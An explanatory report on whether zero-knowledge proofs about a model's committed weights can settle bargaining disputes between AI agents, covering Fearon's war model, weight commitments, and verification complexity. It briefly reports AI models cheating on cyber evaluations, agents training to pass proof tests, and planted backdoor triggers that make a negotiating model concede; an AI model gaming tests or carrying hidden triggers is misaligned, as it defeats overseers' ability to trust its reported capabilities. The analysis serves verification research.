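# Which bargaining-relevant facts about an AI agent can be proved from its weights

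## What bargainers hide and what a proof about weights is

Bargaining theory studies how two sides divide something both want, and why they sometimes fight over it even though fighting leaves both worse off. They fight partly because each side hides information from the other. A bargainer usually knows better than its opponent how strong it is and how little it would settle for, and it can gain by lying about both.

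AI agents offer a possible new solution to this old problem. An agent here means a trained model together with its instructions, tools, memory and computing budget. The model itself is a file of numbers, and cryptographers know how to prove statements about a file without showing the file to anyone. So an agent, or the people who run it, might prove to a distrustful opponent that it is strong and keep everything else secret. This can only work if the fact can be stated precisely in terms of the numbers and the proof is practical for both sides.

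### War as a failed bargain

*Paradigm Shift* (Lake and Wan, 2025) describes a change from seeing war mainly as a pursuit of victory to seeing it as a failed bargain. Much of this work builds on a model from *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995), which tries to explain why two sides fight even though, whatever the outcome, both would have done better to agree on it beforehand and avoid the losses from fighting.

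In the model, two sides, A and B, dispute a prize whose value we set at 1. If they fight, A takes the whole prize with probability $p$, and each side bears its own cost, $c_A$ or $c_B$, whether it wins or loses. On average, fighting is worth $p - c_A$ to A and $1 - p - c_B$ to B. Neither side will settle for less than it expects from a fight, so each has a walk-away point, the worst offer it would still accept (Fearon writes "reservation level"). A refuses any share below $p - c_A$, and B refuses to let A have more than $p + c_B$. Since both costs are positive, there is always a gap between these two numbers, and any division inside the gap is better for both sides than fighting.

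Suppose the prize is worth 100, A wins a fight with probability 0.6, and fighting costs A 10 and B 15. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a fight, and B expects 40 − 15 = 25. A therefore accepts any share of at least 50, and B accepts any split that gives A at most 75. Any share for A between 50 and 75 leaves both better off than fighting. The width of this range, 25, equals the sum of the two costs because settling saves both.

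Now suppose that A's chance is really 0.9. A knows this, but B still believes it is 0.6. A expects 90 − 10 = 80 from a fight and demands at least that. B concedes at most 75, as before. No division satisfies both, so they fight.

| What the sides believe about A's chance | A accepts no less than | B concedes no more than | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both believe 0.6 | 50 | 75 | Room for a deal |
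| A knows 0.9, B believes 0.6 | 80 | 75 | Fight |
| Both know 0.9 | 80 | 100 | Room for a deal |

In the last row, the two sides fight even though some deals would leave both better off. If B knew the truth, it would expect 10 − 15 = −5 from a fight and would rather hand over the entire prize. The fight happens because the two estimates are 30 points apart, which is more than the 25 units of value that fighting destroys.

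Fearon's claim that a deal always exists assumes that there is one true probability of winning, that neither side has a taste for gambling, and that the prize can be divided finely enough. He regards the last assumption as mostly harmless, since states can add side-payments or link one issue to another. He also identifies a separate cause of war, the commitment problem, in which both sides know everything relevant but one of them would later have a reason to break the deal. Proving facts about one's present strength does not by itself help with this problem.

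### Would B really go on believing 0.6?

A has just demanded 80 and looks ready to fight for it. B should arguably take that as evidence that A is stronger than B thought, which makes the example odd.

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, turned this worry into a theorem. They assumed that everyone knows war is wasteful and that war happens only if both sides prefer it to a settlement. If it is also plain to both sides on the eve of conflict that war is coming, fully rational sides never fight out of mutual optimism alone, because each should learn from the other's willingness to fight. Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this leaves out how beliefs lead to war in the usual models. For example, a side that is unsure about its opponent may trade risk for return by knowingly making an offer that a strong opponent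 will refuse.

Suppose, in the same example, that B thinks A is weak with probability 0.75 and strong with probability 0.25. A weak A wins half the time, and a strong A wins nine times in ten, so B's overall estimate of A's chance of winning is still 0.6. B makes one final offer. A weak A accepts 40, but a strong A accepts no less than 80.

- If B offers 80, both kinds of A accept and B keeps 20.
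- If B offers 40, it keeps 60 when A is weak and fights at an expected −5 when A is strong. On average that comes to 43.75.

B offers 40. One time in four this leads to a fight that both sides would have preferred to avoid, even though B reasoned correctly. This version seems the better one to keep in mind because it survives the objection, since B only has to be uninformed, not stubborn. A proof of strength can also greatly benefit the side that receives it. With proof that A is strong, B would offer 80 and keep 20 instead of expecting −5.

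Besides their strength, A and B can hide their resolve, meaning how much cost they will bear rather than concede. Fearon stresses that war can follow from uncertainty about resolve even when both sides agree on who would win. Suppose both sides again accept that A has a 0.6 chance of winning, but A is unsure whether fighting would cost B 15 or 5. B's limit is 75 if its cost is 15, and 65 if its cost is 5. A can safely demand 65, or it can demand 75 and risk a fight worth 50 to it. Demanding 75 is better for A if it thinks the chance that B's cost is 15 is more than 60 percent.

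### Why A's word does not help

A strong A can't convince B just by saying it is strong, because a weak A would say the same. If claiming "I win nine times in ten" raised B's offer from 40 to 80, every A would claim it, so B should ignore the claim. Fearon proves a version of this for his own model, in which the side facing a demand may first announce what it would fight for. If making the announcement doesn't itself reduce that side's payoff, then in any equilibrium where the other side doesn't choose its demand at random, the announcement changes neither the demand nor the risk of war. Repeated dealings can weaken this result, because they give bargainers a reason to protect a reputation for honesty.

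He finds the same thing in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere but had little effect in Berlin, where the German secretary of state had already written to his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg."

Fearon's other case is closer to the subject of AI agents. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan's estimate was better informed, because its intelligence service knew the Russian forces in the region well and its leaders knew how much their own army had improved. Most historians think Japan would have accepted a compromise, but it had no way to correct the Russian estimate. The Russians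 had no reason to believe an announcement about the quality of Japanese forces, and a convincing explanation would have had to reveal how Japan planned to win, which would have made the plan less likely to work.

States therefore resort to signals that a weaker side would find too burdensome to send, such as mobilising troops or building weapons. These signals are informative, but they carry a real risk of starting the war they were supposed to prevent.

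Japan lacked a way to establish the conclusion without exposing the reasons for it, and software agents have the same need. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton note that earlier theory had studied how computer programs that can inspect one another might escape the Prisoner's Dilemma, but had neglected the losses that come from private information. According to Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Zero-Knowledge Predicate Proofs Between AI Agents*, an agent today either sends its counterpart the raw data or asks the counterpart to accept a claim in plain language. Sending the raw data reveals too much, and a plain-language claim is weak evidence, partly because anyone who can insert text into the agent's input may be able to make the agent assert something false.

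The "raw data" on an agent's strength would include its weights, and handing those over would be like publishing the war plan. The opponent could copy the model or study the weights for inputs that make it fail.

### Weights, predicates and commitments

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications, additions and simple non-linear steps. The weights are the numbers that determine this calculation, and a large language model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, and they change afterwards only if someone trains the model further. Anyone with the weights and an input can repeat the arithmetic and get the same score for each possible next word.

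An agent also has tools and instructions, and how much of its strength depends on them is a separate question. For now, this report considers only the file of weights.

A predicate is a precise yes-or-no property that a given set of weights has or lacks. "On these 500 questions, the model's top-scoring answer is correct at least 400 times" is a predicate, because two people with the same file, questions and answer key must reach the same verdict. "This model is good at negotiating" is too vague to be one. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) uses a different kind of predicate, for networks that sort inputs into classes. It holds if every input within a small distance of one particular input gets the same class as that input. A hospital might want a model that rates patients' risk to have this property, so that a typing error in the symptoms cannot change the rating.

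If A proves a predicate without revealing the weights, B needs some assurance about which weights the proof covers. Otherwise A could use one file to prove that it is strong and another to prove that it is harmless. To prevent this, A publishes a weight commitment, a short value that it computes from the weights and some random numbers. The commitment must be hiding, meaning that the value reveals nothing about the weights, and binding, meaning that A cannot later find different weights that fit the same value.

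For a single secret number $v$, a classic scheme, the Pedersen commitment, looks like this:

$$C = vG + rH$$

$G$ and $H$ are public elements of a mathematical group chosen so that adding is easy and working backwards is infeasible, and $r$ is a random number that A keeps secret. For any $v$, some $r$ gives the same $C$, so $v$ can't be inferred from $C$ alone. But A would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to find a second pair $(v, r)$ that gives the same $C$. Systems for whole networks treat a table of weights as a polynomial and commit to that.

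The order of commitment and testing also matters. In *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), the owner of a language model commits to the weights before an auditor picks the test text. If the owner saw the text first, it could train the model to do well on just those passages.

### Certificates and zero-knowledge proofs

Some true statements are hard to establish from scratch but quick to check with the right hint. Take a drawing of points joined by lines, and ask whether three colours are enough to paint the points so that no line joins two of the same colour. For a big drawing, finding such a colouring can take astronomically long. Checking one that somebody else has found takes a moment: go along the lines and compare the ends. The colouring is a certificate, extra data that makes a true statement quick to check. (The cryptographic literature usually says "witness", and counts every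 secret input to the check as part of it.)

Showing the certificate convinces the verifier, the side that checks, but it also gives the certificate away. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It convinces the verifier that the statement is true and reveals nothing else. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson (1991), in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, explain how with locked boxes. The prover, who knows a colouring, does the following:

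1. It shuffles the three colours at random, so that red may become blue everywhere, and so on. It puts the colour of each point in a numbered box, locks the boxes and hands them over without the keys.
2. The verifier picks one line in the drawing.
3. The prover hands over the keys to the two boxes at the ends of that line.
4. The verifier opens them and checks that the colours differ. Then they start again, with a fresh shuffle.

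If the prover has a proper colouring, it passes every time. This property, that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier, is called completeness. If no proper colouring exists, at least one line must have two ends of the same colour or a box without a legal colour in it. With ten lines, the verifier has at least a one in ten chance of picking such a line in each round, so the probability that a cheating prover passes a hundred rounds is below one in 30,000. The proof therefore also has soundness, which means that the prover almost never gets a false statement accepted, whatever tricks it tries.

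The verifier learns nothing about the colouring, because in each round it sees only two different colours, chosen at random, which it could have generated itself. More generally, a proof is formally zero knowledge if anything the verifier can efficiently compute after the exchange, it could also have computed if someone trustworthy had simply told it that the statement was true. On a computer, encryption replaces the boxes.

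Computer scientists had already shown that any statement with a quickly checkable certificate can be translated into a drawing that is three-colourable exactly when the statement is true, and that the certificate translates into a colouring. Goldreich and colleagues therefore concluded that every such statement has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. "Quickly" here means that the number of steps in the check grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the statement.

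Applied to a neural network, with a published commitment $c$ and a predicate that both sides have agreed on, the statement is:

> There are weights $W$, random numbers $r$ and a certificate $w$ such that $W$ and $r$ produce the commitment $c$, and the predicate check on $W$ and $w$ returns "yes".

The prover keeps the weights, the random numbers and the certificate. So any property of the weights that can be checked quickly, given the weights and a certificate, has a zero-knowledge proof. Soundness means that A cannot swap in other weights or claim a test score that the committed model does not reach. Zero knowledge means that B learns that the claim is true and nothing more about the weights.

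A needs no certificate beyond the weights for the 500 questions, since the check is running the model and counting. The predicate of Zhong and colleagues needs one because nobody can try every input in a neighbourhood. Their prover looks for straight lines that enclose each non-linear step of the network from above and below, and uses them to bound how far the output can move. Searching for good lines takes a lot of computation, so it happens outside the proof. The proof covers only the check that the lines are valid, which takes much less.

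A proof can be possible in principle but take too much computation to produce. Modern systems therefore prove the network's arithmetic more directly, without turning the language model into a colouring puzzle. Liang and colleagues report proving times of 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof takes less than half a second. These times cover the network's main operations on a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), not a complete end-to-end audit. Zhong and colleagues need about five minutes for a network of 2.9 million weights, thousands of times smaller than the 13-billion model. The two systems prove different kinds of claim, and the difficulty depends heavily on the kind of claim.

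Gopalakrishna points to a limit that better engineering of the proof will not remove. A proof ties a statement to the committed value but cannot show that the value came from where it was supposed to. For weights, this means that A may prove something impressive about the committed file and then deploy a different model when the talks break down.

The theorem is also lopsided. A drawing that can be filled with three colours has a short certificate, but nobody knows a short certificate that works in general for drawings that can't. Goldreich and colleagues remark that a proof system for a class of statements does not imply one for their negations. Bargainers have reason to care about both directions, because A needs a capability lower bound (a claim that its agent can do at least this much) to show strength and a capability upper bound (a claim that its agent can do no more than this) to show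 harmlessness. If A can prove its strength, B may also start to treat silence as a sign of weakness, which economists call unravelling. But the 0.9 in the example is a chance of winning a fight against B, and A's file doesn't contain that number. Which of the facts that bargainers hide are properties of the weights that a verifier could quickly check?

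## Which bargaining facts depend on the weights alone

Very few bargaining facts depend on the weights alone. One can test a fact by imagining two agents that run the same weights but may differ in everything else, including their instructions, tools, computing budget and opponent. If the fact can be true of one agent and false of the other, the weights do not determine it, so it cannot be proved from the weights alone.

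A model's score on 500 listed questions depends on the weights alone, provided the predicate also fixes how the model picks its answers. A's chance of winning a fight with B also depends on whether A runs the same weights on ten machines or ten thousand, and on how good B's defences are, if it has any.

### Sorting the facts

The walk-away point needs a little arithmetic first. In the earlier example the prize was worth 100, A's chance of winning was 0.6 and a fight cost A 10, so A refused anything below 50. More generally, if A wins with probability $p$, values the whole prize at $V$ and loses $K$ by fighting, the smallest share worth accepting is

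$$p - \frac{K}{V}$$

If A valued the prize at only 50 and still lost 10 by fighting, its walk-away point would fall from 0.5 to 0.4 of the prize. The walk-away point therefore depends on whatever determines A's chance of winning, its losses from fighting and its valuation of the prize.

In the table, F(...) means "determined by", and "set-up" covers everything in the agent other than the weights.

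| Fact | Determined by | What can change it while the weights stay the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers to listed questions under fixed rules | F(weights) | Nothing |
| Inputs that make the network itself fail | F(weights) | Nothing |
| Skill at a task | F(weights, set-up) | Tools, instructions, budget, number of attempts |
| Weak points of the whole agent | F(weights, set-up) | Filters, permissions, flaws in the tools |
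| Value the agent places on the prize | F(weights, set-up) | Instructions |
| Lowest offer the agent will in fact accept | F(weights, set-up) | Instructions |
| Chance of winning | F(weights, set-up, opponent, world) | The opponent's strength, each side's resources, luck |
| Cost of fighting | F(weights, set-up, opponent, world) | The price of computing, the damage the opponent can do |
| Lowest offer worth accepting, $p - K/V$ | F(weights, set-up, opponent, world) | Anything that changes $p$, $K$ or $V$ |
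| Training history | F(weights, training record) | A different route to the same numbers |

Walk-away points appear twice because the lowest offer an agent will accept can differ from the lowest offer it should accept in its own interest. An agent instructed to take nothing below 50 will refuse 45, even if a fight would leave it with 40. Its refusal depends on the weights and the instructions, and a new instruction can change it. Whether 50 was a sensible limit depends on how a fight would turn out. The value of the prize can also depend on facts outside the weights and instructions. If the agent bargains on behalf of a company, the valuation that matters is the company's, which the company may never have told the agent.

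Training history is on the list because B may care where A's model came from, for instance whether it was trained on files stolen from B. The weights alone cannot show this, because someone who copies a model has the same weights as the developer who trained it. A proof about training data therefore has to cover the training record too.

Secret weak points raise a different problem, which DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate with a war between two countries. Country 1 does not know whether country 2's army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point in one of two places, and country 1 can try a sneak attack on either. Country 1 gains $z$ if it guesses correctly and loses more than $z$ if it doesn't. Each place is equally likely, so a sneak attack loses on average and country 1 does not try one. But if country 2 lets inspectors in to see how strong its army is, they will also see the weak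 point. If its army is strong, country 2 may then prefer to keep the inspectors out, and the countries go to war if country 1 thought a strong army unlikely enough.

Showing B the weights would have the same defect as that inspection, and a zero-knowledge proof of strength would avoid it.

### The same weights with other budgets, attempts and tools

People usually think of skill as something a model has. Tests from 2026 suggest that a good deal of it comes from the set-up.

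The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven of them on two cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for a model to attack. One range required a 32-step attack on a company network and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no sign of levelling off, and the operator needed no particular skill to get the gain. With 10 million tokens, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 of the 32 steps in the company attack. AISI reported that it averaged 16 steps in a later round with budgets of up to 100 million tokens.

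Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of its 10 attempts in that later round. The weights did not change between attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.3, the chance of at least one success is about 66 percent in three attempts ($1 - 0.7^3$) and about 97 percent in ten. So whether this model can carry out the attack depends partly on how many times its owner gets to try. Against a real opponent, the attempts would not be independent, because the first failure might alert the opponent.

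McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) made a more controlled comparison in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six models the same tasks from five benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 30 million tokens per run, and let the models submit answers repeatedly. In half the runs, they told the model whether each answer was right.

- On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert questions from many fields, going from the usual 64,000 tokens to 5 million added 11.9 percentage points on average.
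- On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 points.
- On HealthBench, which consists of medical questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of software engineering tasks, the extra tokens added only 0.3 points.

The two large gains are rough because their margins of error are almost as big as the gains, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Feedback made a clearer difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback on whether the answers were right and by 9.3 points without it.

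McFadyen and colleagues also kept the total budget fixed and changed only how they divided it. The results below are averages over the six models, and a task counts as solved if any run solves it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten shorter runs, same total budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
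| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |

Counting a task as solved when any of ten answers is right can overstate a model's ability, because outside a test someone has to know which answer is right. That is easy for a break-in, which either works or doesn't, but hard for a medical question. The best way to divide the budget also differed between models. Three of the newer ones did worse on FrontierMath with ten runs than with one. B therefore can't work out A's strength by assuming a standard set-up. McFadyen and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores are "protocol-dependent".

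There is less evidence on tools alone. McFadyen and colleagues used one simple agent framework, and they warn that custom-built ones can shift scores substantially for the same model and benchmark. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes an apparent case, in which Booz Allen's ranking of models by threat no longer held after an inexpensive program was added. Booz Allen's report was also a sales pitch, so it deserves less weight than the AISI results.

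If skill varies this much with the budget, a curve describes it better than a single number. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI agents, plots an agent's score against the money, time or tokens it uses. METR generally draws the curves for agents as flattening sooner than those for humans, and thinks this is accurate for most tasks today. An agent could then beat a human team when both have a small budget but lose when both have a large one.

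A can still give a proof by writing the set-up into the predicate, specifying the instructions, the tools, the number of tokens, the number of attempts, and the random numbers used to choose between possible next words. Once these are fixed, the result depends only on the weights. The proof then covers the agent only with that set-up, and A could use a different one in the fight.

### The chance of winning belongs to both sides

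No such trick works for the opponent, B, because A doesn't control B and usually can't describe it completely. AISI's hardest cyber range so far illustrates how much a result can depend on the opponent.

According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network that had stronger security than the earlier range and no planted way in. They succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per success, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

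This is strong evidence of skill, but the test conditions limit what it shows. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Earlier AISI ranges also lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts.

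The missing security team is a fact about the opponent, and the head start is a fact about the world. The safeguards are harder to classify. If they are separate filters that screen requests, the public agent and the tested one can share the same weights and differ only in set-up. If training built them into the model, the weights differ too, and a commitment to one file would not cover the other. Even under identical conditions, 12 successes out of 12 do not prove that the model will always succeed, because a model that succeeds 78 percent of the time would do the same in about one of every twenty sets of 12 attempts.

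Economists who model conflict often use a simple formula in which A has fighting strength $m_A$, B has strength $m_B$, and A wins with probability

$$p = \frac{m_A}{m_A + m_B}$$

Suppose A proves that its strength is 3. With no change in A's weights, its probability of winning is 0.6 if B's strength is 2, 0.5 if B's strength is 3, and 0.9 if B's strength is 1/3.

B presumably knows its own strength, so a proof of A's strength, $m_A$, might be all B is missing. In DiGiovanni and Clifton's example, everyone already knows how strong country 1 is, so country 2's strength is all they need to work out the odds. When both sides have secrets, A's proof corrects B's estimate but doesn't improve A's. The weights also don't contain $m_A$, since it includes A's machines, money and tools.

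The two sides could agree on both strengths and still disagree about the formula. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* gives reasons to expect this between AI systems and humans: such a war would have no precedent, both sides would use new kinds of weapons, and they might analyse the same information in very different ways. A proof of strength is still useful because it removes one source of disagreement, but the two sides would have no past wars between AI systems and humans to check the formula against.

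### The specification gap

Let T be any pass-or-fail test that a computer can run on the weights in reasonable time. If A and B agree on T, A can in principle prove that its committed weights pass. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) presents a system that proves scores on a chosen dataset. The paper calls the choice of dataset critical and notes that systems that do well on some benchmarks may do worse elsewhere. A proof therefore settles whether A passed T, but the two sides can still disagree about whether T matters. The specification gap is the difference between what T measures and what the bargainers care about.

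Suppose A wants B to believe that A can win a cyber conflict. That depends on more than the weights of A's model, so A instead offers to prove that the model solves 90 percent of a particular task set. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation by the security firm Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 narrowly defined challenges (91 percent) at least once. On a second suite, which tests whether a model can carry an attack through from planning to recovery from its own failures, it succeeded 59 percent of the time. On a third, which uses real software and hardware, it solved 63 percent of the easy challenges, 30 percent of the medium ones, 39 percent of the hard ones and none of the elite ones. With results like these, A would naturally offer a proof about the narrow challenges, even though B would want to know about the elite ones.

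A model's score also depends on the age of the tasks. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a company blog post that relays OpenAI's figures, gives the model's score as 100 percent on ExploitBench and 39 percent on a version rebuilt with vulnerabilities from the previous three months. A model can also score well without the skill the test is meant to measure. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A proof that covers only the final score would not distinguish a score obtained by cheating from an honest one.

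OpenAI faces the same problem when it rates its own models. A model meets its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if, for example, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. After preliminary tests of Astra, OpenAI could say only that it could not rule this level out. It later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the rating, and AISI said that the Zero Energy results supported the rating. The rating seems reasonable, but it depends on a judgement about real systems based on performance on a simulated one, and a proof that the simulated run took place would not replace that judgement.

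In the earlier example, B thought A was strong with probability 0.25 and could offer either 80, which both kinds of A accept, or 40, which only a weak A accepts. If B thinks A is strong with probability $s$, offering 40 gives B an average of $60(1-s) - 5s = 60 - 65s$, and offering 80 gives it 20. B therefore offers 80 only if $s$ is at least 40/65, or about 0.62.

Now suppose that a strong A always passes T and proves it, and that a weak A manages to pass with probability $q$. After a valid proof, Bayes' rule gives

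$$s = \frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75q}$$

If $q$ is 0.1, B's probability rises to 0.77 and B offers 80. If $q$ is 0.5, it rises only to 0.40, so B still offers 40 and a strong A still fights. The proof is equally sound in both cases, but it prevents the fight only if $q$, the share of weak agents that can pass the test, is below about 0.21.

A weak A has a strong incentive to raise $q$, since passing could double its offer from 40 to 80. Even if A must commit to its weights before B picks the questions, it can still train for questions of that type before committing.

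B could narrow the gap between the test and the real target by supplying the test, ideally a copy of its own network. But if A needs to see the network to run the test, B reveals its defences. The copy also lacks the people who would respond to an attack. B learns much less from a fail than from a pass, because A may have a better set-up that it did not use. A pass shows that the weights are good enough with at least one set-up.

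## How the logical form of a claim decides how hard it is to prove

Suppose A and B have agreed on a test and a set-up, so that the result depends only on A's weights. To look strong, A might claim that some prompt gets its model to break into a copy of B's network. It can prove this with one successful run. If A instead wants to look harmless, it might claim that no prompt does this, which is harder to prove because nobody can try every prompt.

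*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) illustrates the difference with a tiny network that takes two numbers, passes them through three hidden units and returns one number. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. For the inputs 3 and 2 the network returns 3.049, and for 4 and 9 it returns 9.026. Anyone can check these two results by hand. In both cases the output is above the larger input, but this does not hold for all inputs, because for 4 and 93 the network returns 92.79.

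Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, sorts claims about networks by their quantifiers, "there is" (∃) and "for every" (∀). The general form is

$$Q_1\, p \in \mathcal{P} \quad Q_2\, x \in X : \quad \Phi(N_p, x)$$

Here $x$ is an input from an allowed set $X$, and $p$ is an optional change to the input or to the weights. $N_p$ is the network with that change, $\Phi$ is the condition to check, and each $Q$ is either ∃ or ∀. Wurm finds that how hard a claim is to prove depends largely on its pattern of quantifiers and on whether $p$ changes the input or the weights.

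### One input, some input, every input

A point claim, such as "the model solves these 500 tasks", has no quantifier, and running the model on the listed inputs is enough to check it.

An existential claim holds if at least one input works:

$$\exists x \in X : \Phi(N, x)$$

A universal claim holds if every input satisfies the condition:

$$\forall x \in X : \Phi(N, x)$$

"No prompt makes the model break in" is a universal claim, since it means that for every prompt the model fails to break in.

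A model whose input is 40 bits long, about two or three tokens of text, has $2^{40}$ possible inputs, or about 1.1 trillion. If one of them works and A knows which, A can show this with one run. Showing that none works by trying them all takes 1.1 trillion runs, or about 35 years at a thousand runs per second.

Complexity theory makes this difference precise. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have a short certificate that is quick to check, and the class coNP contains those whose "no" answers have one. A question in NP is NP-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every other question in NP. coNP-complete questions are defined the same way for coNP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete or coNP-complete question, and most experts think none exists.

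For ReLU networks, deciding an existential claim is NP-complete and deciding a universal claim is coNP-complete. The certificate for an existential claim is usually the input itself. For inputs that can be any real numbers, *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) describes another certificate that is guaranteed to be short, a list of the units whose ReLU is switched on. Once the list is fixed, the whole network is a linear function, and linear programming can quickly find a suitable input if one exists.

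Existential claims remain NP-complete for networks that round their numbers, as real networks do, if the number format is fixed. *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* (2020) seemed to show that rounding makes verification harder, because it proved that one version of the problem is PSPACE-hard. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and it contains both NP and coNP. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the added difficulty to a richer language for stating the condition, in a version where the number of bits is part of the problem rather than fixed.

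### A network that counts satisfied clauses

The proof that these questions are hard turns a logical formula into a network. The formula is made of clauses, each joining three terms with "or", such as "a or b or not c". It is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Deciding whether such a formula is satisfiable is NP-complete.

Wurm builds the network as follows, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false:

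1. Each variable $a$ gets one input, $z_a$.
2. Two ReLU units compute how true "a" is, and two more do the same for "not a":

$$\alpha_a = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - \tfrac12) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z_a - 1)$$

$$\alpha_{\neg a} = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\tfrac12 - z_a) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-z_a)$$

3. For each clause, the network adds up the values of its three terms to get $s$, and computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$. The result is 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is.
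4. The output is the sum over all clauses.

On inputs of 0 and 1, the output is therefore the number of true clauses. For the formula "(a or b or c) and (not a or b or c)", setting only a to true gives an output of 1, because the second clause fails. Setting b to true as well raises the output to 2. Wurm proves that rounding inputs between 0 and 1 to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so fractional inputs can't beat the best input made of 0s and 1s.

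If the formula has $m$ clauses, the claim "some input makes the network output $m$" is true exactly when the formula is satisfiable. A fast method for checking existential claims about networks would therefore also determine whether formulas are satisfiable. The claim "every input makes the network output less than $m$" is true exactly when the formula is unsatisfiable, so universal claims are hard in the same way. A formula with 40 variables and 170 clauses needs a network with only 501 units besides the inputs.

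It also follows that universal claims can't all have short certificates unless all unsatisfiable formulas do. Czerner, Krauss and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* that short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas would require NP to equal coNP, which few experts believe.

### Averages, triggers and changed weights

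An average claim concerns the mean score over a distribution of inputs, for example "the model solves at least 80 percent of the tasks that this generator can produce". If all inputs in $X$ are equally likely, its form is

$$\frac{1}{\#X}\sum_{x \in X} \mathrm{score}(N, x) \;\ge\; 0.8$$

where $\#X$ is the number of inputs. An exact answer requires counting the inputs that work, which is at least as hard as finding out whether there are any. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) proves that this counting is #P-hard. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many certificates there are.)

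Bargainers rarely need an exact answer, and an estimate takes much less computation. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) gives an exact method for counting the inputs that violate a safety condition and an approximate one with probabilistic bounds. More simply, B can draw inputs at random after A has committed to its weights, and A can prove the point claim for each one. With 1,000 random tasks, the measured success rate is usually within about three percentage points of the true one.

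Sampling is a poor substitute for proving a universal claim. If 3,000 random inputs all fail to trigger a break-in, B can be 95 percent confident that fewer than one input in a thousand would trigger it. With 40-bit inputs, up to about a billion could still do so, and an opponent can search for them instead of drawing inputs at random.

Some claims mix the two quantifiers. B may worry that whoever supplied its negotiating model planted a trigger, a phrase that makes the model concede whatever else the prompt contains:

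$$\exists t \in T \;\; \forall x \in X : \;\; N \text{ concedes on } x \text{ with } t \text{ added}$$

The trigger is short, but it does not work as a certificate because checking it means proving a universal claim. Wurm shows that detecting triggers made of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as text, is complete for $\Sigma_2^P$, the class one level above NP. If the accepted view of these classes is right, no scanner can always answer correctly with a modest number of calls to a program that decides universal claims.

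The proof depends on the finite alphabet. In the counting network, an input of exactly ½ makes both "a" and "not a" count as false, so a trigger made of arbitrary real numbers could leave a variable undecided, which no truth assignment can do. Wurm leaves open whether the problem is equally hard with real-valued triggers. Wurm also suggests that some trigger detectors may "find" triggers that nobody planted because they search over continuous values.

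Finally, a claim may range over weights as well as inputs, as in "no small change to the weights would let this model break in". Such claims matter because an owner can change a model after the deal, for example by fine-tuning it. They also involve multiplying unknowns together. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight $p$ and then by a weight $q$. The output is linear in the input if the weights are fixed, but if the weights are unknown and the input is fixed at 1, then "the output is 1" means $pq = 1$, which multiplies two unknowns. A deeper network produces longer products.

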